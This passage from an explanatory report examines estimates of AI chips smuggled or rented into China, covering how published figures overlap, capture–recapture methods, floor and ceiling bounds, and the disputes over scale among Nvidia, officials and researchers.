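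By November 2026 the gap seemed likely to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a lag of three to six months might grow to nine. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer advanced chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new barriers to distillation. The limits on rented chips and the defences against harvesting arrived within weeks of each other, so a wider average gap next year could not be attributed to either alone. Comparing developers that had relied mainly on rented chips with those that had relied mainly on harvested answers would help separate the two effects, but people outside the companies don't know which developers belong in which group.

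## Combining estimates and judging whether to trust one

A combined total can only cover hardware, because 190 million exchanges with a model can't sensibly be added to 660,000 smuggled H100e. Adding up published hardware figures is also risky. Five well-known smuggling figures are 141,000 H100e for Supermicro, 111,000 for Megaspeed's missing chips, 128,000 to 213,000 for the Malaysian mirror gap, about 44,000 for the Financial Times's $1 billion, and up to 240,000 for Alice Huang's alleged network. They add up to between 664,000 and 749,000, but several of them probably include the same servers, so the lower sum's near match with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is a coincidence.

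### One row per figure

A table with one row for each figure shows where this double counting could happen.

| Figure | Place and period | Amount | Legal status | Evidence | Chips it may share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's total | Into China, through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | Illegal exports, mostly unproven | Known cases and dealers | Every smuggling row below |
| Malaysian mirror gap | Malaysia to China, 2024–25 | $3.2bn | Unknown | Customs totals | Supermicro, Megaspeed, Earthmade, Alice Huang's network |
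| Supermicro | Southeast Asia to China, 2024–25 | 80,000 chips | Charged, not yet tried | Indictment | Malaysian gap, Financial Times |
| Megaspeed | Southeast Asia, 2023 to November 2025 | 50,000 chips | Under investigation; company denies it | Nvidia's inspections | Malaysian gap, Alice Huang's network |
| Financial Times | China, April to July 2025 | $1bn | Press report | Sales contracts, interviews | Supermicro, Malaysian gap |
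| Alice Huang's network | Into China, dates unclear | 240,000 chips | Press report; Reuters could not verify it | Two people who know her | Megaspeed, Malaysian gap |
| Earthmade | Through Malaysia and Singapore, 2024 at least | $300m | Charged, not yet tried | Indictment | Malaysian gap |
| C4ADS's shipments | Through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023–25 | $13.4m | Apparent violations | Shipment records | Dealers' sales in China |
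| King's reported rentals | Any country outside China | 670,000 H100e | Mostly lawful until November 2026 | Press reports | Megaspeed's installed chips |
| H200 and MI325X licences | Into China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips | Lawful | Licence records | None |

The largest possible overlap is between the mirror gap and the two big cases. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, describes the Supermicro servers as travelling through Taiwan and intermediaries in places such as Malaysia. The diverted part of that scheme was worth $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and Megaspeed's missing hardware was worth about $1.7 billion. Together they could account for almost all of the $3.2 billion gap. In that case the customs data would support the two cases but add no chips to the total.

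Monthly data could test this. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025, while China's recorded server imports from Malaysia averaged about $160 million a month. A shipment of that size should stand out in the figures for May or June 2025. If it doesn't, the servers probably took another route, which is plausible because Bloomberg's sources say the buyer was in Bangkok.

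The Financial Times's $1 billion falls in the same months. Epoch AI notes that Supermicro servers came up repeatedly in the newspaper's report, especially at the dealer Gate of the Era, but so did Dell and Asus machines, and nobody has published the proportions. The shipments C4ADS found were in export records, so the Malaysian ones should be part of the $0.6 billion that Malaysia did record, not in the gap.

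The five figures cover only 381,000 H100e if they overlap as much as possible. This assumes that the Malaysian gap consists entirely of Supermicro and Megaspeed servers, that the Financial Times's chips all came through the Supermicro scheme, and that Megaspeed's missing chips are among the 240,000. The last assumption fits badly with the reported chip models, so the true overlap is probably smaller.

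Counts of smuggled and rented chips can also overlap. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe the developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. A count of everything that Chinese developers rent would include such servers, which already belong in the smuggling total.

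The legal status of chips can change after an estimator has filled in the table, because the licence requirement has covered Chinese-headquartered buyers everywhere since November 2023. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that ownership of Megaspeed passed that month from Alice Huang's holding company to a new Singaporean entity, four days before Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. If investigators decide that Megaspeed was in fact a Chinese company, all 136,000 of its chips would count as unlawful shipments, including the 86,000 that Nvidia found in place, but the number of chips inside China would not change.

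The dates an estimate covers also matter. The 136,000 count ends in November 2025, but *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times, found that more than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025. At $34,000 per chip, that is about 23,500 chips, some of which must have arrived after the count ended.

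The licence row is there mainly to keep readers from counting approved chips as delivered ones. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025, less than 5% of the number BIS approved.

### Capture–recapture

The two-list estimate of data centres with Chinese customers was an example of capture–recapture, which biologists use to count the fish in a lake. They net some, mark them, let them go and net again. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. For lists of smuggling cases the formula is

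total = a × b ÷ m

where a and b are the lengths of two independent lists and m is the number of cases on both.

Suppose prosecutors know of 20 diverted consignments, serial numbers in Chinese loan papers reveal 30, and six are on both lists. The total is then

20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

The result is sensitive to the overlap. With four matches the total would be 150, and with eight it would be 75.

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose there really are 100 consignments, but the second list comes from newspapers. Reporters read court files and prosecutors read newspapers, so the overlap might be 15 instead of six. The formula then gives 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40. The two lists contain 35 different consignments, so the estimate implies that only five were missed, when the true number is 65.

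As with the data centres, the estimate is also too low when both groups find large schemes more easily than small ones. Suppose there are 20 large schemes, each with an 80% chance of appearing on each list, and 80 small ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each list has 16 large schemes and four small ones, and about 13 schemes appear on both. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31 schemes instead of 100. Estimating large and small schemes separately would correct this in principle, but the two lists would usually share no small schemes, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

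Epoch AI's own tables show what happens with shared sources. Its diversion list has 12 cases. Its resale list has five of the same cases and, as the only other one with a total, the Financial Times's $1 billion. Treating these as two independent lists gives

12 × 6 ÷ 5 ≈ 14 cases

Journalists and prosecutors would then have found 13 of the 14 smuggling schemes that exist. Epoch AI did not intend the tables for this purpose and allows for a detection rate as low as 10%. Five cases are on both lists because the same reports and court papers covered both how the chips left lawful channels and who sold them in China.

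The total can also come out too high. Investigators keep cases secret for months, so a list of public cases may have too few matches with other lists. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to the buyer in the Supermicro case and the public indictment. A list of public cases drawn up during that gap would have missed a scheme that officials already knew about.

The best second list is one compiled for reasons unrelated to smuggling, such as lenders' records of collateral. Customs seizure records would pair poorly with loan records, because a server seized in Kuala Lumpur can never appear in a Shanghai loan file.

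### A floor and a ceiling

An analyst who distrusts every assumption about undetected smuggling can still set limits on how much leaked. The lower limit is the amount that must have reached China if a given body of evidence is true.

| Evidence accepted | Least that reached China |
|---|---|
| The plea deal in the Hao Global case | 1,776 H100e |
| Also the arrivals that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro, Taiwanese and Earthmade cases | About 16,500 H100e |

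The second row counts at least 13,000 Supermicro chips as one H100e each, which is deliberately low, and assumes that each of the 74 Taiwanese servers holds eight Blackwell chips. The Hao Global case shows why a floor should count only chips that arrived. The Texas investigation that included Hao Global, described in GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, concerned $160 million of shipments destined for Hong Kong and China. At $28,000 per chip, that would be about 5,700 chips, more than three times the number that Epoch AI lists as believed to have arrived.

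Epoch AI's full list of 282,000 H100e is not a floor, because it includes chips that may never have reached China.

For a ceiling, the estimator starts with everything sold and removes whatever cannot have been smuggled:

ceiling = chips sold − chips in the United States − lawful sales to China − chips verified elsewhere

About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 72% share for the United States accounts for 14.4 million of them. Subtracting those and the lawful foreign sales to China, which ChinaTalk puts at about 460,000, leaves 5.1 million before any verified chips are deducted. That is more than the 3.6 million that Epoch AI's shares give for third countries, because China's share may already include smuggled chips.

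The ceiling is far too high to be an estimate, since it would be right only if every chip in Europe, Japan and the Gulf had been smuggled, but it can still be used to discredit a very large claim. At the top reading, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts is 3.8 million H100e, which would be about three-quarters of all the chips included in the ceiling. Even allowing for the larger supply in 2026, the low reading of 900,000 H100e is much easier to believe.

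Every H100e that inspectors verify in a third country lowers the ceiling by one. EconoTimes reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants investigators to determine exactly how many chips Nvidia and its customers supplied to each data centre. A full count in Southeast Asia would probably lower the ceiling by more than a million H100e.

The floor and the ceiling differ by a factor of about 300. Epoch AI's interval is far narrower because it includes a judgement about undetected smuggling, though Epoch AI says the evidence does not let it choose confidently between detection rates of 10% and 80%. An analyst who gives a range of plus or minus 10% should explain how they measured the undetected part.

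### ChinaTalk's two totals

A correct estimate of smuggling should also fit how much computing China does. The earlier check on rentals relied on ChinaTalk's two counts of China's total computing power, which agree at about 2.8 million H100e. Aqib Zakaria's count of chips has a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Nick Corvino's count of workloads has four steps:

1. Answering users, ranking videos, analysing surveillance footage and similar work keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
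2. Chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, so this work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster runs for about four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. The two add up to about 558,000. Only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any moment, so the fleet is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or about 2.8 million H100e.

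The 20% comes from conversations and from the range that other people use, and Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

| Share of the fleet in use | Implied total | Effect of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | −510,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 million | −130,000 |
| 30% | 1.9 million | −60,000 |

ChinaTalk says that one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100e, which is the average over the range from 10% to 30%. Near 20%, one point moves it by 130,000 to 150,000.

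Even that is large compared with Zakaria's smuggling estimate of 452,000. If the chips were in use 24% of the time instead of 20%, the workload total would fall to about 2.3 million, and Zakaria's other categories would account for all of it. The check therefore can't distinguish heavy smuggling from none.

Errors in the workload estimates are multiplied in the same way, because each H100e of constant work adds about nine to the total (1 ÷ 0.55 ÷ 0.20). Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. If the true figure were double, the total would rise by about 410,000 H100e, almost as much as all the smuggling.

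There is also a problem in the last step. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones. On that definition, he should divide only the chips at work by 20%. These are the 237,000 from the first step plus an average of about 34,000 for training, since 298 million hours spread over a year is 34,000 chips running constantly:

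271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

This is half the published total and less than the 1.8 million that Zakaria thinks China owns, excluding rentals. The estimate returns to 2.8 million only if the share in use is about 10%, the bottom of Corvino's range. The agreement between the two counts is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### The dispute over scale

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about a third of the computing power inside China and about 3% of the world's. People who think the flow is too small to matter rely on the 3%, while those who think it has undermined the controls rely on the one-third share. Epoch AI adds that xAI, a leading American developer, had about 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025. But xAI can use its chips together on one model, while many smuggled chips went in small lots to separate buyers, so the two stocks are not equally useful.

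Nvidia has an interest in a low estimate, since evidence of heavy smuggling strengthens the case for limiting its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He gave no number. Nvidia has still found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), although Megaspeed blocked some of its inspections.

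The absence of proof is informative only if Nvidia could have found it. Huang testified that the company has very little visibility beyond its direct customers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. The Business Times reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability of large-scale smuggling at 50%. If Nvidia had a 90% chance of noticing it, a truthful "no evidence" would lower that probability to 9%. If Nvidia had only a 10% chance of noticing it, the probability would fall to 47%.

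The figures attributed to US officials differ widely. According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), Bloomberg reported in October that officials believe smugglers have moved at least 115,000 restricted chips, about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. But SemiAnalysis says the Commerce Department agrees with its own estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which would be more than 600,000 chips on even the most cautious conversion. The 115,000 may be only a lower bound. Officials also have mixed incentives, because a large figure supports requests for more enforcement staff but suggests that existing controls failed.

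McGuire calls Southeast Asia a massive smuggling hub. He worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and wants licences for large shipments to untrusted buyers worldwide. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, he points out that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. This is good evidence that the region imports chips for other people's use, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because data centres that rent to foreign customers would produce the same ranking.

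Estimates of rented capacity differ just as much. ChinaTalk says renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites credible estimates of a fifth, which he says could become a third next year. If China has about 2 million H100e at home, as Epoch AI's figures imply, a fifth would be 500,000 rented H100e and two-fifths would be 1.3 million. King's 670,000 would be a quarter. Miller's figure therefore looks slightly low, unless some of the rentals in King's count had not yet started.

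The research groups have policy views of their own; ChinaTalk, for example, wants the government to make cloud companies identify their customers. But CNAS and ChinaTalk have published the code behind their smuggling estimates, so a sceptic can change the detection rate or the number of dealers and see how the estimate changes. Outsiders cannot do that with Nvidia's statements, the officials' figure of 115,000 or SemiAnalysis's gigawatt figures.

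### A checklist for a single figure

Seven questions are usually enough to tell what a figure is worth. The table answers them for the two most quoted smuggling figures.

| Question | "660,000 H100e smuggled" | "240,000 chips moved into China" |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity is it? | Computing power physically taken into China | Chips that one network allegedly handled |
| Which period? | Through 2025 | Not clear |
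| Which unit? | H100e, so the mix of chips matters | Chips, some of them older A100s |
| Was it legal? | No, but courts have tested few of the cases | No for chips that entered China; usually yes for chips rented out from Malaysia |
| What does it overlap? | Supermicro, Megaspeed and dealers' sales; no rentals abroad | Possibly Megaspeed's 136,000 imports |
| Which assumption drives it? | The detection rate | That two sources are right and the chips left Southeast Asia |
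| What would change it? | Serial numbers in a random sample of Chinese loan files, matched to known cases | A published count of the chips in Megaspeed's warehouses |
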